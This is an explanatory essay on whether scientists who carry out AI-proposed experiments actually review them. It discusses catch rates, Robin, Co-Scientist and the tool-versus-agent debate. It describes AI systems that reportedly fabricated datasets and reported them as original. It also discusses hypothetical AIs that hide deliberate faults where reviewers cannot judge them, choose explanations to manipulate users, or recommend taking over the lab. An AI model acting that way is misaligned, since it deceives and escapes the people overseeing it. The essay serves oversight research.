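# Whether human execution of AI-proposed experiments amounts to real review

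## AI-proposed experiments, and what it takes to review one

An AI-proposed experiment is a literature search, data analysis or laboratory protocol that an AI system suggests and a person carries out. Scientists have taken up such suggestions seriously since about 2024, as large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) became good enough at reading papers and planning lab work for their plans to be worth trying. Two of the best-known systems are Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. *Nature* published papers on both in May 2026. According to Nature Asia, both teams stressed that a scientist would always be in the loop.

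That assurance is also used to argue for safety. The argument is that a program that can only suggest experiments cannot contaminate a culture or mix the wrong reagents, and a person can always stop a bad plan before carrying it out. Engineers can build systems without that human step. Adam chose its own tests on yeast genes and ran them with its own robotics. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes it as the first machine to make new discoveries by running its own experiments. But many systems built on language models still need people to run their experiments, and for those the safety argument depends on what people do with a plan before they follow it.

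The executor is the person who carries out a proposal, and may be a senior scientist, a student, a technician or a contractor. Approval means letting a proposal go ahead, whether or not anyone examined it, and rubber-stamping is approval without examination. Review requires the executor to examine the proposal with enough attention, knowledge and authority that they would probably stop or change a faulty one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it, can lead an executor who means to review a proposal to rubber-stamp it instead.

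### Who carries out the proposals, and what they receive

A search is the simplest kind of proposal. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot how to find every trial of a drug for liver scarring, and gets back a list of databases with a string of search terms to paste into each. If the string lacks an older name for the drug, the researcher will miss the trials that used it, and nothing on the screen will show that they are missing. In newer systems, the researcher may not handle the search at all. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that read 151 papers to choose a way of testing drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and then about 400 more to propose 30 existing drugs, which the scientists received as a ranked list.

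In Robin, the scientists uploaded their measurements after each experiment and named the kind of analysis they wanted, and a component called Finch wrote and ran the code. For ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, Finch's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in the rate at which retinal cells swallowed test particles. A human analysis of the same experiment showed a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, and both found an increase, but anyone who accepted Finch's figure without repeating the analysis would have believed the effect was more than four times as large as the human analysis found.

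OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an unusually clean case of AI-proposed changes to a laboratory protocol. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve a standard method of cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy the result. In each of five rounds, the model proposed eight to ten variants of the joining reaction, 44 in all. Scientists ran them, counted the bacterial colonies and fed the best results into the next round. The improved reaction, combined with a separate change to the step that gets the DNA into the bacteria, raised the yield 79-fold. Apart from clarifying questions, the scientists added nothing of their own to the prompts.

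The people who carry out AI-proposed experiments differ greatly in expertise. Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who had decades of experience, used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs against liver fibrosis. He picked two candidates from his own reading and the system picked three. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. In *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave their system to two junior researchers who had never edited genes. One knocked out four genes in lung cancer cells and the other switched on two genes in melanoma cells, both on the first attempt. Qu and colleagues encourage users to watch the system and correct its mistakes, but newcomers have little knowledge to help them do so.

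Some executors know even less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked through five tasks over eight weeks without human guidance. One group had access to leading language models. People with so little experience may be able to follow a protocol, but they probably could not judge one. In a highly automated laboratory, the executor may never read the plan. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, GPT-5 designed plates of small protein-making reactions for a robotic facility run by Ginkgo Bioworks. For these experiments, the staff mostly prepared reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines.

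Executors usually receive a set of instructions and a case for following them. Robin attaches a report to each drug with the reasons for trying it and its possible drawbacks, and CRISPR-GPT explains its choices as it goes. In both cases, the system that made the proposal also wrote the argument for it. Executors seldom get a reliable estimate of how confident the system is. AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, reports its confidence in each part of each prediction, but Google DeepMind acknowledges that nobody has yet achieved the same for open-ended scientific reasoning.

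People who carry out AI-proposed experiments do change them, but a change is weak evidence of review because it may not require anyone to ask whether the plan is sound. Robin suggested feeding the retinal cells labelled fragments of photoreceptors, and the team used commercial beads instead because they were available. In the cloning project, the laboratory postponed any reaction that needed a reagent it did not have.

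### Tools, oracles and agents

Writers on AI safety sort systems by how much they do on their own. A tool AI calculates and reports options but leaves every action to people. An oracle only answers questions. An agent carries out the actions it chooses. Google DeepMind uses "agent" more loosely, for a language model with a goal and the means to pursue it, such as planning, querying databases and running code. A system can therefore be an agent in this sense and still need a person to do the lab work.

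The label describes the set-up more than the model. In the cloning project, people carried out GPT-5's experiments, while at Ginkgo software turned its plate designs directly into instructions for robots. King's six-level scale of scientific autonomy marks the same boundary. At level 2, the system may propose experiments, but people must repeatedly select, approve or pass on information. At level 3, it selects and executes experiments itself, within a question and a set of permitted actions that people fixed beforehand. The argument that human execution provides safety applies to level 2, and it assumes that people give some thought to what they select and approve. The safety literature is divided on whether a level 2 system whose every suggestion people carry out differs in any way that matters from an agent.

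### Three things a review might guard against

The familiar worry is that a proposal will be wrong or unintentionally dangerous. Smith and colleagues found two such designs among the 480 plates they ran. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a required volume and overfilled the wells. In the other, an error in converting nanolitres to microlitres left only glucose and ribose in every well, so the wells made no protein. Each mistake wasted one plate. King points out that a wrong command in a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard, whereas a false sentence is merely undesirable. To catch such errors, reviewers have to check each proposal individually and know the subject, sometimes in depth. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind's interviewers that one invented claim on page ten can invalidate a whole output.

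A series of experiments can also go in a direction nobody chose, even if no single experiment is faulty. This happened, harmlessly, in the cloning project. The first screen measured each reaction once and carried the best performers forward. One family of reactions gave very variable results, so a single lucky measurement could keep the whole family in later rounds, and many of the top reactions showed smaller effects when the scientists retested them. Each reaction was reasonable to try, but the rule for choosing the next batch skewed the work, and the team saw this only by going back over the series and repeating the measurements.

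The same drift could be dangerous. A dozen permissible experiments, each altering one property of a microbe, could add up to a strain that no safety committee would have approved as a single project. An executor who checks each protocol on its own merits will approve all twelve. Le Cong, a Stanford geneticist who worked on CRISPR-GPT, compares laboratory AI to self-driving cars and told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that people should move up to setting destinations: "We do not need humans to always execute the driving." That would help with drift because someone would have written down the goal, but only if that person kept checking the work against it. The executor, who sees one day's protocol, is badly placed to do this.

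The last possibility is a proposal meant to mislead. King observes that science suits AI partly because nature does not try to fool the experimenter, even when results are noisy or hard to interpret. There is no such guarantee about an AI system that proposes experiments. Published cases of faulty AI research do not settle whether any intent lay behind them. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes tests of two automated research systems by Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues. One system reported accuracy of 95 and sometimes 100 per cent on data to which the researchers had deliberately added noise, which made such scores impossible. Both seemed at times to have invented a dataset, analysed it, and reported it as the original. The article does not show that either system intended to deceive, but a reader of the final report would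 be misled either way.

Deliberate faults can be harder for a reviewer to catch than honest mistakes. Honest mistakes do not depend on who is checking, so some fall in areas the executor knows well. A system trying to get a bad proposal approved would put the fault where the executor does not look or cannot judge, and would give a convincing reason for it. The rate at which people notice ordinary errors is therefore, at best, an upper limit on the rate at which they would notice deliberate ones.

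### Look, notice, act

Whatever the kind of fault, a person stops it only by doing three things. The executor has to look, which means reading the proposal as something that might be wrong and not merely as a recipe. On looking, he or she has to notice the fault. And having noticed, the executor has to act: refuse, change the plan, or take it to someone who can. The share of faulty proposals that people stop or correct before carrying them out, the catch rate, is then

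catch rate = P(look) × P(notice, given a look) × P(act, given notice).

Each probability in the formula is conditional on the previous step, so the steps need not be independent. The formula assumes only that nobody notices a fault without looking, or acts on one without noticing it. All three probabilities refer to the faulty proposals, so an executor who studies the unfamiliar plans and skims the routine ones has a low P(look) if the faults are in the routine ones.

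The Chinese newspaper article *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026) describes a case where all three steps happened, though after the first pass of the analysis. A Stanford molecular geneticist gave the AI system Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two types of DNA region. The scientist noticed the omission and corrected it, and the system then found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells. Someone who didn't know what the column was for could have missed the omission even after looking just as carefully.

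Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory receives 200 proposals in a year, of which 4 are faulty. Its executors look properly at half of the proposals, notice 30 per cent of the faults in those, and act on 80 per cent of the faults they notice. The catch rate is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12, so on average the laboratory would catch 0.48 of the 4 faulty proposals and run the other 3.52. If each fault is caught or missed independently, the chance that all four go through is 0.88⁴, or about 60 per cent.

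None of the three figures looks alarming alone, and 80 per cent for acting is rather good, but multiplied together they give a catch rate of only 0.12. Even three steps at 90 per cent each give a catch rate of only 73 per cent. The product can never exceed its smallest term, so if the executors in the example looked at everything and acted on everything they noticed, they would still catch only 30 per cent. Perfect noticing would raise the catch rate to 0.40, compared with 0.24 for always looking and 0.15 for always acting. An instruction to "check more carefully" may therefore do little in a laboratory whose people lack the knowledge to see what is wrong.

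In practice, review fails at different steps. At Ginkgo, a software filter checked every design for format, volumes and available reagents, and rejected some. The rest went to the robots, including both flawed plates, and the staff's job gave them little occasion to look at the designs. The two newcomers using CRISPR-GPT took part in every decision, so they may well have looked at what it proposed, but one would expect them to struggle to notice problems. King, whose views 张 also reports, holds that AI-written protocols often look complete but turn out to be unreliable, and compares following one to an inexperienced cook making a soufflé from a recipe. The scientists in the cloning project were presumably competent to notice a poor idea, but OpenAI deliberately kept their opinions out of the prompts so that any improvement would be the model's own. OpenAI had placed its safeguards earlier,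 by choosing a benign system and limiting the scope of the task, which is a sensible way to make review at the bench matter less as long as the limits hold.

### Why approval rates cannot settle the question

A laboratory can easily count how many AI proposals its people approve, but the approval rate does not measure scrutiny. It does not support the conclusion that 98 per cent approval is rubber-stamping or that 60 per cent is rigour.

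If 2 per cent of the 200 proposals are faulty, a perfect reviewer rejects the 4 faulty ones and approves 196, or 98 per cent. Someone who approves a random 98 per cent without reading any also approves 196, but on average only 0.08 of the 4 proposals they reject are faulty. The approval rate is also uninformative if more proposals are faulty than expected, because a reviewer who rejects only 4 of 20 faulty proposals, and no sound ones, still approves 196.

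| Executor | Faulty proposals among 200 | Faulty ones stopped | Sound ones stopped | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 4 | 4 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| Approves a random 98% | 4 | 0.08 | 3.92 | 98% | 2% |
| Weak reviewer, worse proposals | 20 | 4 | 0 | 98% | 20% |

If *f* is the share of proposals that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of sound proposals that the executor wrongly stops, the approval rate is 1 − *fc* − (1 − *f*)*r*. Only the approval rate is observed, and *f*, *c* and *r* are all unknown. The executors in the earlier example, with their catch rate of 12 per cent, would approve 99.8 per cent of proposals if they never stopped a sound one. Rubber-stamping would approve 100 per cent, a difference of about half a proposal a year.

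A low approval rate is not reliable evidence of careful review. Thakur (2026) writes in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* that researchers using Co-Scientist decide which proposals warrant testing, and such selection can look like strict review. Robin proposed 30 drugs in its first round and the team tested only the top five, an approval rate of about 17 per cent. But the ranking came from a tournament in which another language model compared the drugs in pairs, using a prompt that drew on experts' earlier choices. The scientists could have rejected the other 25 simply by following that ranking. Ghareeb and colleagues say that scientists can review the ranking before testing, but for the first round they report only that they selected the top five.

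Among executors who approve the same share of proposals, the catch rate, or the share of faults they catch, distinguishes real reviewers from rubber stamps. It has to be read alongside the share of sound proposals wrongly stopped, because a person who refuses everything catches every fault. Refusing a sound proposal can also mean missing a large improvement. GPT-5's most effective change to the second half of the cloning procedure was to spin down the bacterial cells, remove half the liquid and resuspend the cells before adding the DNA. This raised the yield of that stage more than 30-fold, but biologists generally avoid such handling because they consider these cells fragile, and a careful reviewer might well have struck out the step.

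The catch rate is harder to measure than the approval rate because it requires knowing which proposals were faulty, including those that were approved. Smith and colleagues learned of their two bad plates after the plates had run. One contained only glucose and ribose and produced no protein, so its fault was easy to notice. A fault that produced a plausible number could have stayed in the data without being counted. This is the reason to test reviewers with planted faults, which are errors that someone deliberately adds to proposals and records.

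## Three views of the person who runs the experiment

The dispute over what a human executor adds began in 2012, before the systems that now propose experiments existed. It was then about AI far more capable than any of the time, and its main example was Google Maps. Some writers hold that the person who acts on an AI's output is a safeguard. Others hold that the person soon comes to carry out the AI's choices with little resistance. A middle position holds that the person stops some kinds of fault and lets others through, and that which kinds depends on how the laboratory arranges the work.

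### The person as a safeguard

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the safeguard view its best-known form. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. On his account, both use existing data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but a tool only displays that action, along with its likely effects and other high-scoring actions. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it.

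Karnofsky gave two reasons for thinking a tool safer. Nothing happens until the user decides to act, and the program does not maximise anything by displaying one answer rather than another. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive the user. A user can check for such mistakes in the ordinary way, but if the program were tuned to win approval, the user would also have to distrust the explanation that came with a proposal.

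The scheme is relevant to laboratory work because of how it handles data collection. Critics had objected that a program may need new data to score its options, and that gathering data is an action in the world. Karnofsky replied that a tool would take its data as fixed. If more data would improve the answer, the tool could display what to collect and why, and people would decide whether to collect it.

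In the forum discussion of the article, one commenter imagined someone asking a much more intelligent Google Maps for the fastest route from New York to Albany. The program diverts self-driving cars to measure the traffic, and the cars run over pedestrians. To prevent this, the commenter proposed forbidding the program from altering anything beyond its own working data. An engineer could later ask it which data would be useful, or how to gather them cheaply, and would then decide what, if anything, to do.

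The engineer in this example is well placed to review because he or she asked the question, understands roads and traffic, and loses little by doing nothing. Another commenter pointed out that the protection weakens as the plans grow. People would get most of the benefit of a very capable AI by following long, complicated plans they didn't really understand, and by doing so they could bring about something they never intended.

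Karnofsky also expected developers to let a tool skip particular steps of human review once it was clear that the steps worked as intended. That is sensible if the record shows what the reviewers would have caught, but a long run of approvals would not show that.

The independent writer Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that so many drivers follow Google Maps that its directions change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. (In Braess's paradox, each driver takes the quickest available route and everyone ends up slower.) Google also learns from where its users go and, Gwern assumes, constantly tests changes that might increase use. On this account, the tool works much like an agent that acts through drivers. Any driver can refuse a route, but no single driver sees the overall pattern or can do much about it. An executor who sees one day's protocol is no better placed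 to see or change the overall direction of the research.

### Who chooses the experiments in Scientist AI

Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no motive to mislead was plausible for route planners. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) doubt that it holds for current AI, because companies train models to imitate people, who sometimes deceive, and to maximise rewards, which can encourage cheating. To remove the motive, they propose a Scientist AI that would explain observations and estimate how probable an answer is, without goals of its own. In their account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act, and goals. They argue that removing any one of these would remove most of the risk of losing control, and their design removes the goals and most of the means.

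People would do the experiments, but the passage on research gives them a smaller part than they would have in a modern version of Karnofsky's proposal, with the scientist as the check. The system starts from data and keeps many theories, each with a probability. An experiment generator then samples experiments, favouring those whose results would best distinguish between the theories. Humans can then "perform or simulate" them, and the new data start the next round.

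The quantity that the generator favours is information gain. For an experiment *e*, theories *t* and outcomes *o*, it is

IG(*e*) = Σ P(*t*) P(*o* | *t*, *e*) log₂ [P(*o* | *t*, *e*) / P(*o* | *e*)],

summed over all theories and outcomes. Suppose there are two equally likely theories. If one predicts a positive result for certain and the other a negative one, the experiment yields one bit, which settles the matter. If they predict a positive result 90 and 10 per cent of the time, it yields about 0.53 bits, and if they make the same prediction it yields nothing. Developers would train a network to estimate this quantity from simulated cases: pick an experiment, pick a theory, and simulate the result as if the theory were true. The system could therefore choose among experiments before anybody had run one.

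The formula does not measure harm. An experiment on whether some mutation makes a virus spread more easily could score highly because nobody knows the answer. Bengio and colleagues foresee dangerous or unethical experiments, and propose also using the Scientist AI as a guardrail against them. It would estimate the probability that a proposal breaks a safety rule on some plausible reading of the rule, and would block the proposal if that probability were too high. So the generator chooses the experiments, the guardrail rejects the dangerous ones, and people supply the results. A scientist could presumably still refuse, but the safety argument concerns the system that makes the proposals and does not rely on refusal. Citing Scientist AI as support for the idea that human execution is a review is therefore a misreading.

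Bengio and colleagues also describe how a user could undo the design. The user asks the system what to do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened, and repeats. Ordinary research with an AI follows the same loop. In their own version, the generator looks for informative experiments instead of ones that bring about a desired result. OpenAI's cloning project did aim at a desired result, a higher yield. People had chosen that goal and it was harmless, but an agent could have run the same loop.

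Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further and try to prove that training would rarely produce a system with hidden goals. Their bound has the form

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the factor by which training could increase that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten thousand. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both expectations rest on arguments rather than measurements, since nobody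 has yet built the full system.

The proof covers only hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, the safety of agents that developers build on the predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The generator and the guardrail draw on the same data, so a hazard that the data do not reveal could get past both. If the design works, many of the remaining faults will be honest mistakes, which a knowledgeable executor has the best chance of catching. The proposal would still need a competent reviewer to catch them, but it does not provide one.

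*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, warns that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might list steps that include building an agent to do it. Anyone who followed the list would end up with the agent after all. The post also argues that an AI that cannot intervene in the world will be bad at learning cause and effect. This seems too strong, because people would intervene by running the experiments that the generator picked. But the experiments would happen only as fast as people could run them, which gives laboratories a reason to remove people from the process.

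### The person as a relay

People consult an AI because they mean to act on what they learn. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that once somebody reads an oracle's output and acts on it, the output is one of the causes of the events it describes. Bengio and colleagues accept this and grant that one may view even an oracle as an agent that works through its users. The relay view adds that the users offer little resistance.

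Gwern claims that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before carrying them out. This doesn't require laziness. If a tool has been right 200 times, an hour spent reading its next plan closely will seem wasted, and usually will be. Meanwhile the person loses practice. Gwern mentions drivers who follow GPS directions and can no longer judge them. Another example is the American drone programme, where the air force struggled to recruit enough pilots and there were signs that operational pressure was turning the human controllers into rubber stamps.

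The chess example is closer to laboratory work. In advanced chess, people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players mostly let the program play and chose among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

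Scientists working from a ranked list of drugs are doing roughly the same thing as choosing among an AI's suggestions, so the history of chess suggests that their contribution may also shrink. But a chess team is trying to win, and a person who overrules a much stronger program usually lowers its chances. A safety reviewer is there to stop dangerous experiments, and one who blocked nine sound proposals for every dangerous one might still be worth having in a laboratory that handles pathogens.

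None of Gwern's examples comes from science, and none includes a count of how often people checked. They make it plausible that scientists check less over time, but they don't show that this happens.

Gwern also makes an economic argument that doesn't assume anyone is careless. By Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If people account for half the delay in a trading decision, improving the program can at most double the overall speed, and a competitor who removes the people gains a large advantage.

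How strongly this applies to research depends on the kind of proposal. If an experiment takes a week, including an hour to read the plan, skipping the reading shortens the cycle by 0.6 per cent. If an AI runs a data analysis in ten minutes and a person needs fifty minutes to check it, skipping the check makes the work six times as fast. People will therefore probably stop reviewing searches and analyses sooner than slow bench work, unless a laboratory runs so many experiments in parallel that its staff run short of time to read the plans.

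Gwern seems to have been right about the direction of the market. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion eleven years after Karnofsky's article, one participant credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but judged that Gwern's prediction was winning, because people were turning generative AI systems into agents as fast as possible. A tool might even recommend becoming an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of the owner's resources, and that the AI is one of the most powerful of them. A planning tool asked for the quickest way to find a drug could therefore honestly propose that it run the laboratory. All this is evidence that competition removes people from the process, but it is much weaker evidence about how carefully they work while they are still part of it.

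### Plans that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute doubted that attention would be enough. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he imagines an AI that recommends a DNA sequence whose protein, it predicts, will cure cancer. When the user asks why, the answer depends on how the protein folds, which people cannot work out for themselves. Even a user who reads every word with great suspicion has to take the central claim on trust.

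AlphaFold can now predict the folded shapes of many proteins, so a user could check the claim with a different program, and a laboratory could make the protein and measure its shape. But a correct fold does not show that the protein is safe or cures anything. A person who checks one program against another is also trusting that the two do not make the same mistake.

Developers might instead require an AI to propose only plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this creates a new problem, because the program would have to predict how each possible explanation would affect the user's beliefs and choose among explanations on that basis. In an example he borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program predicts that the patient will despair and die by suicide if told that death is certain, which would end the disease at no cost, so it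 tells the patient that. The patient can understand the explanation, but the program chose it for its effect on the patient's behavior.

A defender of tools replied in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* that such a program is really an agent, since a tool would tend to separate finding the answer from deciding how to present it. Today's language models do not separate the two. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Gwern notes that raters easily fall for text that is fluent but wrong or beyond their own knowledge. Such training can produce explanations that are better at winning approval than at exposing faults, even if nobody intends it.

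Yudkowsky conceded that he could not say exactly what anyone gains by routing a plan through a human, though he had thought about it a good deal. He did not conclude that approval is worthless, and he wrote that a designer would have to understand how approved and unapproved actions differ in risk. The catch rate partly answers his question, because it measures the gain for faults that somebody can eventually recognise. It cannot be measured if nobody can trace a plan's consequences even afterwards.

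He also observed that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix on their own, because getting a person's advice would be more trouble than it was worth. People and programs work as partners mainly where the program still cannot do something. In many laboratories, it cannot do the physical work. If the executor is there for that reason, the laboratory may never have considered whether he or she can judge the plan.

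### Not knowing what one does not know

A lack of knowledge does more damage when people don't recognise it, and *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI can keep scientists from recognising it. In an illusion of explanatory depth, scientists believe that they understand a phenomenon better than they do. A researcher who has read an AI's well-written report on a drug may feel able to judge the drug but only be able to repeat the report. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe that they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the AI. Someone who picks the best five from a list of thirty may examine all thirty with care and never ask what the list left out. In an illusion of objectivity, the AI seems to have no point of view, although it reflects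 its training data and its developers.

Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, think people will readily trust AI in research. Earlier experiments found that trust rises when a task seems objective, human bias is unwelcome, the workload is high or the task is hard. Messeri and Crockett also expect scientists to be most at risk outside their own fields, where people tend to trust AI more and are less able to tell when a result is too good to be true. The risk may be low for work that scientists could have done themselves, such as writing familiar code.

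This claim is weaker than Gwern's, because Messeri and Crockett do not say that scientists rubber-stamp what AI gives them. Much of the psychology they draw on concerns students and the public, and they leave to future research how expertise and career stage change the risk. If they are right, though, asking executors whether they understood a proposal will not reveal whether they did.

*Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, a response to a different article on the same theme, includes the objection that critics mistake the limits of individual scientists for failures of science as a whole. No scientist understands everything, but colleagues correct one another. This is a fair defence of published knowledge. It helps less with safety at the bench, because a colleague who finds an error a year after publication cannot prevent an accident that has already happened.

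### The person as an uneven filter

Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) take a position near the middle in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*. Two of them are sociologists and one works in a law faculty, and their article is an opinion piece without new data. They ask how people can remain "meaningfully engaged" with AI systems that are hard to understand, not only whether people are present. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automating routine work leaves operators to deal with rare and serious failures while depriving them of the practice they need to do so.

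Leonel da Silva and colleagues present considerations on both sides. Scientists may rely too much on AI and lose skills. A young researcher trained in automated laboratories may never learn how a pipette feels when something is off, or when to doubt an automated result. But scientists are also becoming warier. In surveys by the publisher Wiley, the share of researchers using AI rose from 45 per cent in 2024 to 62 per cent in 2025, while the share worried about hallucinations (confident false statements) rose from 51 to 64 per cent. Da Silva and colleagues interpret this caution as improvised risk management. That may be right, but worried researchers are not necessarily careful, and these figures do not show whether anyone read AI output more closely.

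Leonel da Silva and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains indispensable. Their main case is A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley whose developers announced in 2023 that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. Two chemists, Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reanalysed the results and found that none of the compounds was new, and *Nature* later published a correction. The episode is good evidence that experts can find such faults, but it doesn't show whether the people who run experiments would find them, because A-Lab automated the experiments and nobody was there to refuse to run them. Palgrave and Schoop worked after publication, with specialist knowledge and the full results.

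Leonel da Silva and colleagues contrast A-Lab with the work of a team led by Nathan Szymanski, which they praise for keeping human researchers in the validation of an autonomous laboratory's materials. This example is doubtful, because the paper they cite has the same leading authors and almost the same title as the A-Lab paper that *Nature* corrected, and so appears to be the same work. Their other example is better. A mobile robot ran hundreds of chemistry experiments to improve a light-driven catalyst, while researchers set the limits, interpreted the trends and decided when to change course. Those researchers did not review individual experiments, but they were well placed to notice if the whole series was drifting.

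Leonel da Silva and colleagues argue that human judgement is indispensable and that AI threatens it, so they do not quite hold the middle position that people predictably catch certain faults and miss others. Their remedies are to register AI methods in advance, give journal reviewers checklists, and make human oversight a condition of grants. Most of these measures apply before the experiment begins or after it ends.

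The middle position is more precise if we distinguish slips, such as a wrong unit, from errors of reasoning, such as choosing a drug whose target is inactive in the chosen cells. A technician might be good at spotting slips and bad at spotting errors of reasoning, while a senior scientist who seldom works at the bench might catch a moderate share of both. The figures below are invented, and the last row assumes that the two readers miss faults independently.

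| Who reads the proposal | Slips caught | Reasoning errors caught | Catch rate if half the faults are slips | Catch rate if one in ten is a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| Senior scientist | 50% | 60% | 55% | 59% |
| Both | 90% | 62% | 76% | 64.8% |

With the same attention and effort, the technician is a fair safeguard against the faults in one column and does little more than pass on those in the next. A better model would probably make fewer slips, so a larger share of the remaining faults would be the kind the technician misses. A laboratory might then see its catch rate fall and blame complacency when the cause was the changed mix of faults. A system trying to get a bad proposal through would face the technician's 5 per cent catch rate, whatever the average.

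The middle position, "it depends", is compatible with almost any result. To be useful, it has to predict before the test which people will miss which faults.

### Where the views part

Karnofsky describes a user who considers each option, and Gwern expects users to stop doing this as they come to trust the AI. Both could be right about different stages of the same project. Evidence from a scientist's first week with a new system would settle little, since people tend to be careful with anything new. If scientists still read proposals closely after a long run of good ones, that would count heavily against Gwern. Evidence that they had stopped reading but still believed they were the check on the AI would count against Karnofsky.

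Yudkowsky's doubt would remain even if everyone read everything, because it concerns what a reader can see. The views disagree about how much expertise helps with this. If specialists reliably find planted faults in their own fields, assigning proposals to the right people would provide much of the protection needed. If they do little better than newcomers, Messeri and Crockett's suggestion that AI is less risky within one's own expertise is much weaker, and so is the case for the middle position as the table presents it.

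The views also differ, less obviously, in how much time they assume review takes. Those who see a safeguard tend to assume it takes none, which is nearly true for a driver glancing at a map. In a laboratory, review takes hours of skilled work, and most of those hours turn up no problems because most proposals are sound. Whether people keep doing it probably depends on how long the experiment itself takes, how many proposals arrive at once, and whether anyone has set aside time for them to review.

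They also disagree about whether doing the work teaches the executor anything that reading the plan would not. If it does, execution is a check that careful reading cannot replace, and Leonel da Silva and colleagues are right to worry about losing it to robots. But someone who follows a recipe without knowing what should happen may learn very little. Handling the materials also reveals a fault only after the work has begun, which is soon enough to prevent a month of wasted experiments but may be too late if the fault is dangerous.

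## Do scientists check AI proposals before carrying them out?

Scientists who use AI to write analysis code usually check it, most often by running it and seeing what happens. Far fewer say they read it first. For laboratory protocols, the best evidence comes from a few published projects, which show who chose the experiments but reveal little about how closely anyone read the plans. None of this work measures how often scientists check searches. All of it concerns working scientists, so we don't need to extrapolate from doctors or software developers, but the figures on code are self-reported.

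### Analyses: run first, look afterwards

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program. Each respondent described one recent task, how they used an AI tool for it, and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. Almost all worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and about 40 per cent were student research assistants. Most used ChatGPT.

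O'Brien and colleagues labelled each account with the checks it explicitly mentioned. They counted "I tested it" as running the code, and applied the label for automated tests only when an account clearly mentioned something like unit tests, which are small programs that compare code's output with known answers. Twenty-one accounts were too vague to label, so the shares below are of the remaining 506. Many accounts mentioned more than one check.

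| Check that respondents reported | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
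| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Worked through the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a different AI | 0.4% |

About 93 per cent of accounts mention at least one check, but this includes running the code, which already carries out the proposal. At most 31 per cent mention reading the code, consulting documentation or asking the AI for an explanation, and some of those people may have run the code first. One respondent usually reviewed code only after seeing that it worked, and admitted to "frequently running untested code".

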